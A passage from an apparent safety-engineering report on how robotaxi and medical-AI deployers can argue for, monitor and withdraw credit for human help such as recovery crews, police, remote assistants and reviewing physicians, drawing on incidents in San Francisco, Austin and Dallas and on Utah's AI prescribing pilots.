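Handing control to a person can be part of the strategy, but Hawkins and colleagues list five difficulties the deployer must consider. People need time to take over, and by one cited figure a driver takes around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering. They are poor at monitoring for long periods and lose skill when handovers are rare. They may override a system that was behaving safely. It may also be unclear whether the person or the system has authority at a given moment. The guidance also covers handovers that fail because no operator is available, when continuing autonomously may be the safest option left.

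The method also requires a record of which risks each stakeholder is willing to bear. Hawkins and colleagues observe that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. They give the example of a car's occupants and other road users, but the point also applies to an officer who has to push a taxi out of traffic. If the strategy depends on that officer, the record should state whether the police force has accepted or refused the risk.

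The method concentrates on a single system before deployment, so a deployer has to add its own argument about 200 stopped taxis waiting for ten crews. A taxi with a broken driveshaft may never have left its ODD, so its stop belongs under the method's separate claim about hazardous failures. The recovery claim therefore has to support both that claim and the one about leaving the ODD, or the deployer will have argued for rescue in fog but not after a breakdown.

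### Supporting people in the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) presents an argument template from Edge Case Research, an American safety company. The template's three pillars cover the organisation's safety culture and management ("Live It Right"), the design ("Engineer It Right") and the service on the road ("Operate It Right").

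Supporting people appear in the safety argument mainly as "operational controls", which reduce risks that the design has not removed. Examples include routes that avoid school zones, preventive maintenance and, during testing, safety drivers. Under the third pillar, a deployer has to show that these controls are in place and that its fault trees, which trace each hazard back to its causes, give the right rates for those causes.

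A safety case that relies on a recovery crew would need evidence that the crew exists and that it arrives in time. Rosters and inspections can show that there is a crew with a working truck. The fault tree would contain an event such as "no crew arrives within fifteen minutes", and experience on the road must confirm its expected rate. Wagner and Carlan warn that audits measure an operation's inputs rather than its results. A deployer could pass every audit of its rosters even if traffic delayed its crews.

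They also propose "interfaces" between safety cases, which list what each case assumes and what it guarantees. The interfaces are meant to connect the case for the automated driver with the case for the vehicle around it, but the idea also suits contractors. If the deployer assumes a tow truck will arrive within 30 minutes and the towing firm guarantees one within 45, comparing the two lists exposes the gap. The police would usually have no guarantees to list.

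### Manufacturer and operator in the HORIBA MIRA framework

The company that builds a driverless vehicle may not be the one that operates it. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering consultancy and its partners prepared for Britain's transport department, therefore proposes separate safety cases. The manufacturer writes one for the vehicle, and the operator writes one for its deployment on particular routes. One company may do both. The proposals concern low-speed vehicles, though the consultancy also considers faster ones.

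The operator is mostly responsible for recovery. Its safety management system must include recovery procedures where they apply, and coordination with recovery firms and the emergency services. Everyone who comes into contact with a recovered vehicle must know that it has automated functions. The emergency services must be able to disable a vehicle at an accident scene.

However, one of the manufacturer's claims depends on the operator's work. The manufacturer has to describe every minimal risk condition (MRC) its vehicle can enter, and someone has to judge each one against the actual streets. HORIBA MIRA suggests that stopping in lane could be acceptable if other traffic can pass safely and recovery is timely, but not if drivers would have to pass dangerously against oncoming traffic. A manufacturer that employs no recovery crews cannot show that recovery is timely, so it should state the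 longest wait it has assumed, and the operator should show that it can recover vehicles sooner.

The framework also shows how a later change in operations may contradict an assumption that the manufacturer never wrote down. If the operator closes a depot to save money, for example, the closure may invalidate the manufacturer's claim about stopping in lane without either company noticing.

HORIBA MIRA requires that a vehicle not behave hazardously if it asks for input and receives none, and that the safety case consider at least two simultaneous faults as well as common-cause failures. A taxi that stays still until somebody answers may not meet the first requirement, because the danger from passing traffic grows while it waits. The operator therefore needs a separate claim about the length of the wait.

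### An argument that rests on police help

The following argument for the stopped taxi uses the invented figures from earlier in this report. With those figures, the safety claim holds if taxis stay stopped in the lane for less than 20 minutes on average. G marks a goal, S a strategy, C context and A an assumption.

- **G1.** Taxis standing in traffic lanes cause fewer than one injury crash in 10 million trips.
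  - **C1.** The service covers city streets but no motorways.
  - **A1.** The police will respond to stopped taxis.
  - **S1.** Multiply how often taxis stop, how dangerous each minute is and how long they stand.
    - **G2.** At most one trip in 10,000 ends with a taxi standing in a lane. *Evidence:* service records.
    - **G3.** Each minute there carries at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury crash. *Evidence:* records of crashes involving stationary vehicles.
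    - **G4.** Taxis stand for about 18 minutes on average. *Evidence:* records of 300 stops, training certificates for 400 officers, and the police control room's telephone number.

A reviewer can write objections into the diagram itself. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists notation for such challenges among the revised material, and *Syntax in YAML*, a guide to a tool for drawing GSN, calls them "counter goals". This argument should attract several:

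- A1 is really a claim. In the 300 stops, officers moved the taxi 100 times, after five minutes on average, and the crew took 25 minutes in the rest. If the crew had cleared every taxi in 25 minutes, there would be one crash in 8 million trips, and G1 would fail.
- G1 also fails if officers move the taxi in fewer than a quarter of stops. The records make it unlikely that last year's true rate was so low, but they cannot rule out a new police chief who orders officers to leave taxis alone.
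- Nothing in the argument explains how the police learn of a stop. Officers may have come across the taxis by chance.
- The certificates and the telephone number do not show that anyone will come, or how soon.
- The records may contain no city-wide power cut, when the police would have more urgent work.
- The police have not agreed to any of this.

### The same claim resting on controlled resources

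If the deployer opens more depots and contracts with a towing firm, it can leave the police out of the calculation but still record what they do.

- **G1.** Taxis standing in traffic lanes cause fewer than one injury crash in 10 million trips.
  - **C1.** The service covers city streets but no motorways.
  - **C2.** Officers moved the taxi before the crew could in a third of ordinary stops. The argument takes no credit for this.
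  - **A1.** The city lets recovery trucks use bus lanes. If it stops doing so, the average in G4 rises to 19.3 minutes and G1 still holds.
  - **S1.** Multiply the same three quantities, counting only the deployer's staff and contractors as helpers.
    - **G2 and G3.** As before, with the same evidence.
    - **G4.** Crews clear taxis in 17.4 minutes on average, counted from the moment the taxi stops.
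      - **G5.** An alarm that does not depend on the ADS reports every stop within two minutes. *Evidence:* tests with the ADS switched off.
      - **G6.** On ordinary days, which account for 95% of stops, crews take 12 minutes on average. *Evidence:* unannounced drills and records of 600 stops, with an estimate of the crew's time wherever an officer moved the taxi first.
      - **G7.** In events that strand many taxis, which account for the other 5%, crews take 120 minutes on average. *Evidence:* the city's history of power cuts, and an exercise without the mobile network.
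      - **G8.** The towing firm will send four extra crews within an hour, ahead of its other customers. *Evidence:* a signed contract and two unannounced call-outs.

This version uses all three treatments. G5 to G7 are claims with evidence, G8 is a condition the firm has accepted, and A1 is stated with its consequence. Under HORIBA MIRA's division, the manufacturer would supply much of the evidence for G2 and the operator would supply G4.

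It is a better argument, but a reviewer should still challenge it:

- G7 is fragile. G1 fails if crews average more than 172 minutes in a disruption, or if disruptions cause more than about 7% of stops. One exercise and a short history of power cuts cannot rule out either.
- For a third of the ordinary stops, the crew's time is an estimate. In a sample of these, the crew should drive to the scene anyway, to check the estimate.
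- Police help may be hidden in G3. If officers or passers-by were directing traffic around the vehicles in the crash records, a minute without them is more dangerous than the figure suggests. The same objection applies to the first version.
- The crew may need an officer to hold back traffic while it works. Then G6 depends on the police after all.
- The towing firm may have promised several customers that they come first.
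- G1 leaves out the crash that may happen as the taxi brakes, the ambulance stuck behind it and the danger to the crew. Each needs its own claim.

The deployer can answer most of these objections itself by running more exercises, hiring another crew or checking how often officers held back traffic. However, it cannot answer the main objection to the first version, because only the police can commit their officers to coming.

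## Checking in service that the help arrives and works

A contract and a good drill are evidence that outside help will work when the service opens. After that, the deployer has to check that the help still arrives and works. Several well-documented incidents with driverless taxis show how the help can fail, often in ways that would not show up in an average response time.

### The car that did not wait

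On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over. Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using an investigation that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, dragging the pedestrian |
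| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and audio |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |
| 2 minutes | A bystander's call alerts the emergency dispatchers |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews are at the scene and ask the remote staff to keep the car still |
| 20 minutes | Cruise classifies the crash as minor |
| 2 hours | Cruise reclassifies it as major |

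The robotaxi got its answer in five seconds, which is an excellent response time, but it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. A deployer that monitored only response time would have logged this as a success. The deployer also has to record whether the vehicle was still waiting when the answer came.

Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if the public wants the road cleared. He suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move sooner. A target for clearing lanes quickly could have the same effect, so the deployer should not apply it to stops after a crash.

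The remote staff could see and hear that the car had hit somebody, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. An ambulance service's records would show a quick response, although a stranger had called for help. A safety case that credited the remote staff with making that call would have been wrong on that point.

Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator, at least one interviewee said that staff "aborted" the plan because it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice, which would also have shown Cruise that the plan was too laborious to follow.

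The response went better in a later crash, when a Waymo braking from 17 mph hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The student reported minor injuries. One success does not establish a rate, but deployers should log successes as carefully as failures, because calculating a success rate requires both.

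### Wrong answers from remote staff

In January 2024, a wrong remote command sent a Waymo through a red light. Koopman concluded from this that bad remote advice can cause dangerous driving in practice. A case from two years later is better documented.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

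The ADS had already done the right thing, and remote assistance undid it. The credit for remote assistance must therefore be the harm that right answers prevent minus the harm that wrong answers cause.

Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the human-comparison rule might treat the error leniently. But the car had stopped to send the assistant that one question, and the assistant's job was to answer it.

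The bus's cameras recorded the event. Without that footage, Waymo might have had only a log of a promptly answered request and a resumed trip, with no crash to prompt a review. A deployer that waits for crashes or complaints will miss most wrong answers, so it has to check a sample of answers against the recorded video.

Random checks work for common errors but not for rare ones. If reviewers check *n* answers and find no dangerous mistake, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Checking 3,000 answers could support a claim of fewer than one dangerous mistake in 1,000, but the earlier example of fewer than one in a million would take three million. The deployer can learn faster by giving assistants recorded scenes with known answers, including rare scenes such as a bus with its stop arm out, as long as these tests do not delay real requests.

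Fixing the software may not be enough. Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. The passing on 12 January came a month later, another followed on 14 January, and the NTSB was investigating one more from 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the January incidents when it published its preliminary account on 3 March. But new software cannot prevent an assistant's mistake unless it changes the questions the car sends or how the car uses the answers.

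### Too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

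SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had stranded the cars.

During the power cut, Waymo's cars sent more requests than its remote staff could answer. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the power cut disabled the staff, some of whom work in the Philippines, so a test of whether they could keep working during a power cut in San Francisco would have missed the problem. The deployer has to test the staff with the number of requests that such an event would produce.

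Emergency services can phone the company if a car gets stuck, but this backup failed at the same time because the surge in requests also delayed answers on that line. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Assembly Bill 1777 now requires companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. The phone line and the remote assistants would fail the removal test for independent backups, because the same surge slowed both.

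Waymo's own crews and tow trucks did nearly all the physical recovery. The company counted 62 manual retrievals, and first responders had to move a car in two cases. This supports crediting resources the operator controls with moving cars, but the counts don't show how long recovery took. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. These add up to more than 50 hours of stopped time, but the true total, which a risk estimate needs, could be far higher.

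The order in which staff free the cars also matters. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to move particular cars first. A system that handles each request separately may answer many of them without clearing the street.

About ten robotaxis had already stopped together in the North Beach neighbourhood in August 2023. Two months later, SFCTA's *San Francisco’s Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023) warned that power cuts, mobile network failures and software faults could each disable many vehicles at once. A safety case written after that warning would have little basis for treating a power cut as unforeseeable.

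Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the city that it had also changed how it prioritises problems and improved its staffing for major incidents, though it gave no numbers. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer human checks. The deployer should monitor how often cars wrongly enter dark junctions as well as how many requests they send.

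### Public staff as the fallback

By 8 August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to Mission Local (2023). Koopman and Widen put the later total at 74. Some cars drove over hoses or towards firefighters, and one firefighter smashed a window to make a car stop, so not every report describes a rescue.

In other cases, firefighters needed a stationary car moved and had to wait for the company. In June 2023 a Waymo blocked a fire engine inside its station and took more than two minutes to move, even though the engine had a serious call. Two days later a driverless car blocked the same engine, and the company took more than eight minutes to put the car into manual mode. In May a Waymo employee told a firefighter that neither the employee nor the firefighter could move the car.

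Eight minutes would meet the fifteen-minute target in the earlier example. But KALW (2023) quoted San Francisco's fire chief as saying that a fire can double in size in one minute, so a deployer needs a separate and much shorter limit for cars that block emergency vehicles. That limit should be measured from when the crew first tries to get help, because a city transport official told Mission Local (2023) that companies often left first responders' calls unanswered for several minutes.

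The day with the most reports was 21 March 2023, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees. There were four reports that day, too few to establish a pattern, but this is what we would expect if bad weather both strands cars and keeps the fire service busy.

The total of 55 is also a poor measure of how often cars need public help. Most of the reports date from May 2023 onwards, when the companies were expanding, and incidents were counted only if a firefighter wrote a report. The city's broader count of incidents that interfered with traffic, public transport and emergency services exceeded 600 by September, according to SFCTA (2023).

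An officer may need the company's help to move a vehicle, as a more recent case shows. On 28 May 2026 a gas explosion and fire in Dallas killed three people. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes body-camera footage of a deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, finding an empty Waymo sideways across the street. Banda told it to go forward and reached in for the steering wheel before the car connected to a remote assistant. After more than 30 seconds the assistant said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to drive the car, but the assistant first asked for his agency and badge number. The exchange took about three and a half minutes.

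Waymo replied that the car had been making a three-point turn and yielding to traffic, and that other vehicles passed unimpeded while Banda dealt with it. If the deployer alone decides what counts as a blocked street, its monitoring figures might leave out this disputed case.

According to Audacy, Banda drove the car only after somebody unlocked it remotely. If an officer needs the company to unlock the car, police help depends on the company's network too. A deployer that credits police help during a network failure has to show that officers can take control without the network.

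### A study of public incident records

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected publicly documented cases in which a driverless vehicle stopped badly or failed to respond properly to people. They drew on news reports, a legislative hearing and city filings. They sorted the cases by the part of the driving system that seemed to have failed: perception (recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out).

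The table by Tandon and colleagues has eleven entries, seven of which fall into two categories each. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five. In one entry, several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Tandon and colleagues conclude that stopping is not enough and that vehicles need to understand gestures and spoken instructions. They cite research in which software recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, though under controlled conditions.

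If that worked on the street, an officer could direct a stopped taxi without waiting for the company. Police help would be faster and less dependent on the network, but an officer would not be more likely to come.

The study is useful for finding hazards but not for estimating a failure rate. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, that organisations report incidents inconsistently and that no central system collects the reports. Five of the eleven entries come from a single hearing in California in 2024, and one concerns a food delivery robot. Some entries cover a single event, but another covers repeated stops across San Francisco.

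The categories also describe faults in the vehicle, so they do not show which helper failed or how long the road stayed blocked. Even basic facts can be uncertain, including who moved the vehicle, which a deployer has to know to calculate credit. In March 2026 a Waymo briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Tandon and colleagues write that first responders steered the car away by hand, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a video in which a police officer talks to the company through the car's speakers, and the car drives away after at least a minute.

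### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's main defence is its safety record. It told San Francisco that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the city. Its chief safety officer said that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

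The crash record is strong evidence that the cars drive well, and fewer crashes mean fewer calls for ambulances. But it is weak evidence about whether outside help arrives and works.

Crash counts leave out harm that happens without a crash. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes doesn't raise the count, even if the patient dies. In 2023, San Francisco officials complained that neither state nor federal data covered the interference they were seeing.

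The record also reflects any help the cars received. If police officers cleared some stopped cars before anyone hit them, that improved the record, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing how often they did it.

Crashes involving stopped cars may also be too few to noticeably change the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 500, and that two of the 100 involve taxis stopped in traffic lanes. If slower help raises those two to twelve, the total rises to 110, which is 78% fewer than human drivers would have had instead of 80%. The risk that the helpers are supposed to control would have increased sixfold, but the change in the total would look like ordinary variation.

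Waymo has also given more relevant figures. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found police in San Francisco were frequently called to stalled robotaxis. Waymo's operators had also asked for welfare checks on passengers who did not get out. The company told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%. That is the right kind of measure, but the percentage alone does not show how many calls remain or whether calls per trip fell.

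### What to monitor

The deployer should measure each part of the help that its safety case relies on:

| Indicator | What to count |
|---|---|
| Time to answer | The time from when the taxi needs help until a qualified person starts on the problem, including unanswered calls. Report the emergency services' line separately |
| Waiting after a crash | The share of crashes after which the taxi stays still until a person has checked around and underneath it |
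| Time to clear | The time from when the taxi stops until the lane is free, and who cleared it |
| Wrong advice | The share of checked answers that were wrong, by type of request, with dangerous errors separate from those that only cause delay |
| Calls on public services | Calls and staff time per 10,000 trips, from the city's records as well as the deployer's |
| Drills with the link cut | How long staff take to notice a stopped taxi, reach it and move it without the mobile network |

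The deployer should report the longest cases as well as the average for both times. During the San Francisco power cut, a dispatcher waited 53 minutes, but the average for the whole month could still have looked acceptable.

Calls on public services are worth counting even if the safety case gives the police no credit, because a rise may be the first sign that the deployer's own help is getting worse. An earlier example used a comparison with human-driven taxis to set a limit of one police rescue per 500,000 trips. At that rate, a service with two million trips a month would average four rescues a month. Ten or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, so the deployer should then look for a cause.

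The drills should test the steps that people tend to assume will work. For example, with the link cut, the crew or an officer may be unable to open the taxi or switch it to manual driving. The deployer should choose the time and the crew at random, and run the drill with an empty taxi on a closed road. It should also run a separate exercise in which the operations centre receives as many simulated requests as a city-wide power cut would produce.

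Somebody outside the company needs to see the results. Companies are unlikely to volunteer them, having refused to give Senator Markey's office their intervention rates. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the San Francisco power cut showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). If the deployer doesn't publish the figures, it can give them in confidence to its independent assessor and to the city.

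### When to withdraw credit

Withdrawing credit means no longer counting a helper in the safety case. The helper can keep working, but the deployer has to recalculate the risk without that help. If the safety claim no longer holds, the deployer has to restrict the service until it does, for example by running fewer taxis or avoiding fast roads.

The safety case itself supplies some of the limits. In the earlier argument based on controlled resources, taxis may stand in a lane for 20 minutes on average. Crews take 12 minutes on ordinary days, which account for 95% of stops, and 120 minutes in disruptions, which account for the rest. If nothing else changes, the claim fails once the ordinary average passes 14.7 minutes:

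0.95 × 14.7 + 0.05 × 120 ≈ 20

A monthly check against that limit would be unreliable in a small service. Suppose there are 25 ordinary stops a month, and clearing times vary about as widely as the gaps between random events, with many short and a few very long. If the true average is 12 minutes, the monthly average will exceed the 14.7-minute limit about one month in eight. If the true average has worsened to 16 minutes, the monthly average will be under the limit more than a third of the time. Averaging the last 100 stops reduces false alarms to about 2% and missed failures to about a fifth, but that many stops take four months to collect. The deployer should therefore investigate when the average reaches a lower figure, say 13 minutes, without waiting for proof that the limit has been passed.

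Some failures justify withdrawing credit after a single event:

- A taxi moves after a crash before anyone has checked around and underneath it. The deployer should stop crediting remote staff with preventing harm after crashes until it has corrected the fault.
- The helpers cannot cope with an event that the safety case said they could handle, such as a power cut.
- An outside organisation withdraws from its agreement, or fails to send what it promised.
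- A drill shows that a crew cannot open or move a taxi without the network. The crew then gets no credit for network failures, though it may keep its credit for ordinary days.

A single wrong answer from an assistant is harder to judge, because the safety case should already allow for some wrong answers. The deployer should withdraw credit for that type of request if the error rate exceeds the allowance, or if the error has a cause that would affect many answers, such as a camera view in which flashing lights are hard to see. In the meantime, the taxi could stay stopped until a second assistant agrees with the first.

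Suppose the towing firm in the earlier argument fails to send its four extra crews when called out without notice. Without them, the average wait in a disruption might rise from 120 to 180 minutes. The overall average would then be 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 180 = 20.4 minutes, just over the limit. The deployer could hire other crews, or take enough taxis off the road to bring the wait back down.

Credit should also expire when the conditions it was based on change. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 the fleet was too large for them. A deployer could make the credit depend on a new drill whenever the fleet grows by 25%, a contractor changes or a software update alters which requests the taxis send, and at least once a year otherwise.

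The deployer should write these limits down before the service opens and give the decision to someone who does not run the operation. Cruise first classified a crash with severe injuries based on its remote staff's description of a minor collision, and took two hours to reclassify it as major. People managing an incident may not know how serious it is, and may have reasons to hope it is minor.

Restoring credit should require new evidence that the repair works. Announcing a fix is not enough, since Waymo's cars still passed stopped school buses after its recall. After a wrong answer, the deployer can test assistants and cars on recorded scenes like the one that went wrong. After a power cut, it cannot wait for the next one, so it has to repeat the exercise with a realistic number of requests and show that the queue now clears in time.

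## Medical and conversational AI that hands over to people

A prescribing app or a chatbot can hurt people by giving bad advice. The deployer may depend on a physician to catch a wrong prescription, or on a friend to reach a user who has told the chatbot they want to die. The tests for a recovery crew apply here too, although people may have days instead of minutes to act.

### Three stages of review in Utah

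On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its app issues first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The app scores the acne from photographs taken from five angles and picks a treatment from a restricted list, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's account of the agreement, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The list contains only creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that the pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne but excludes some for safety reasons, such as pregnancy or a weakened immune system.

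Physicians review the app's work in three stages:

| Patients | When physicians review | Where the prescription is by then | What the review can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before it goes out, every case | Still with the company | Prevent harm |
| Up to about the 500th | Afterwards, every case | At the pharmacy, or in use | Limit harm by stopping the treatment |
| Later patients | Afterwards, a sample | In use, perhaps for weeks | Detect errors, and limit harm in the few cases checked |

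Suppose the app prescribes a cream to a pregnant patient who should not use it. In the first stage, a physician who notices the error can reject the prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the physician has to reach the patient, who may already have used the cream. In the third, most likely nobody looks at the case.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly spot checks of at least 10% in the third. If prescriptions are spread evenly over time, a wrong one is reviewed after half a day on average with daily reviews, and after three and a half days with weekly reviews. A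 safety case that credits the second stage with limiting harm needs to specify the review interval.

Checking a sample of prescriptions protects future patients more than current ones. Say the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and physicians check a random 10%. Even if they recognise every error they see, they will take ten months on average to find the first dangerous one. By then about ten patients will have received a dangerous prescription.

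Pharmacists can still prevent harm in the later stages by questioning a prescription before they fill it, and they can see from the record which prescriptions came from the app. But Nolla does not set their workload or training, so they are an uncontrolled resource. Crediting them would require evidence that they catch this kind of error. Patients can message a physician at any time and have weekly check-ins, which may limit harm once they notice a problem.

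The best argument for loosening the review is that acne creams can do little damage. Nolla's chief executive said the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If the safety claim would hold without any review, the safety case doesn't need to credit the physicians' review, and the first two stages serve mainly to gather evidence. That argument doesn't apply to riskier drugs or younger patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company was exploring birth control and hoped eventually to treat patients from the age of 13.

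### How often clinicians catch errors

In the first stage, the harm prevented depends on how many errors the physicians notice. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, and according to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct them adequately.

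Chemical plants assume that an operator answering an alarm fails one time in ten. These physicians failed about seven times in ten, but their job was harder in one respect because nothing alerted them to the bad drafts. Reviewing a stream of mostly correct work is more like being a safety driver than answering an alarm. The study was also a small simulation of correspondence, so its failure rate can't be applied directly to acne prescriptions.

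Nolla's agreement calls for two physicians to review each prescription in the first stage. If each missed 70% of errors independently, both would miss 49%. But they see the same photographs and patient answers. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the app and both physicians may miss it for the same reason, in which case the second review adds almost no protection.

An AI's suggestion can mislead the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

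| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think comes from AI.

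Human review works much better in some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a person correcting a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said, whereas the physicians judging AI-drafted replies had to work out the right answer themselves. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

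A safety case should therefore credit a reviewer only at a rate measured on the same task with the same information, and subtract the harm from reviewers who replace a good recommendation with a bad one. This harm can occur because a physician does not always improve on what a model can do alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

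### When agreement is the test for removing the reviewer

Nolla can move to a stage with less review only if the reviewing physicians agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions and the app misses no "hard stops", cases in which it should send an unsuitable patient to a physician.

The first condition has a flaw, because inattentive reviewers make it easier to pass. Suppose the app is wrong in 10% of cases. Reviewers who noticed every error would agree with 90% of its prescriptions, and the app would fail. Reviewers who noticed only 30% of the errors would agree with 97%, and the app would pass:

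0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.97

Nolla reports that, before the pilot, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The app may well be accurate, but reviewers who tend to defer to it could produce the same figure. The company could have physicians choose a treatment before they see the app's choice. It could also plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as no planted prescription can reach a pharmacy.

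The second condition is strict, but few cases test it. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Planting cases would help here as well.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how human review can be used in a safety argument. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients without one might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office answered that the pilot was in its first phase, in which physicians review every recommendation.

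That answer credits the physicians and doesn't meet the board's objection without them, so the state will need a different argument for the later phases. Crediting them fits the controlled-help rule, since Doctronic's own physicians do the reviewing. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added that the AI must pass complex cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can ask for one. The handover works only if the AI recognises that a case is complex, and the option to ask for a physician works only if somebody outside the company notices a problem.

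Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a physician. The reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. This 9% is the best available sign of what the review contributes, because those renewals would otherwise have gone out. The sample was small, and the results come from Doctronic's physicians, though the state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

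The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that, after about three months, it knew of no serious safety incidents. A clinician had authorised every request up to then, so the record reflects the AI and the clinicians together. Doctronic's analysis of the cases in which clinicians disagreed with the AI is more relevant to a phase without prior review. The company rated the risk in those cases as "minor-to-moderate" or lower, and it should ask outsiders to rate them too.

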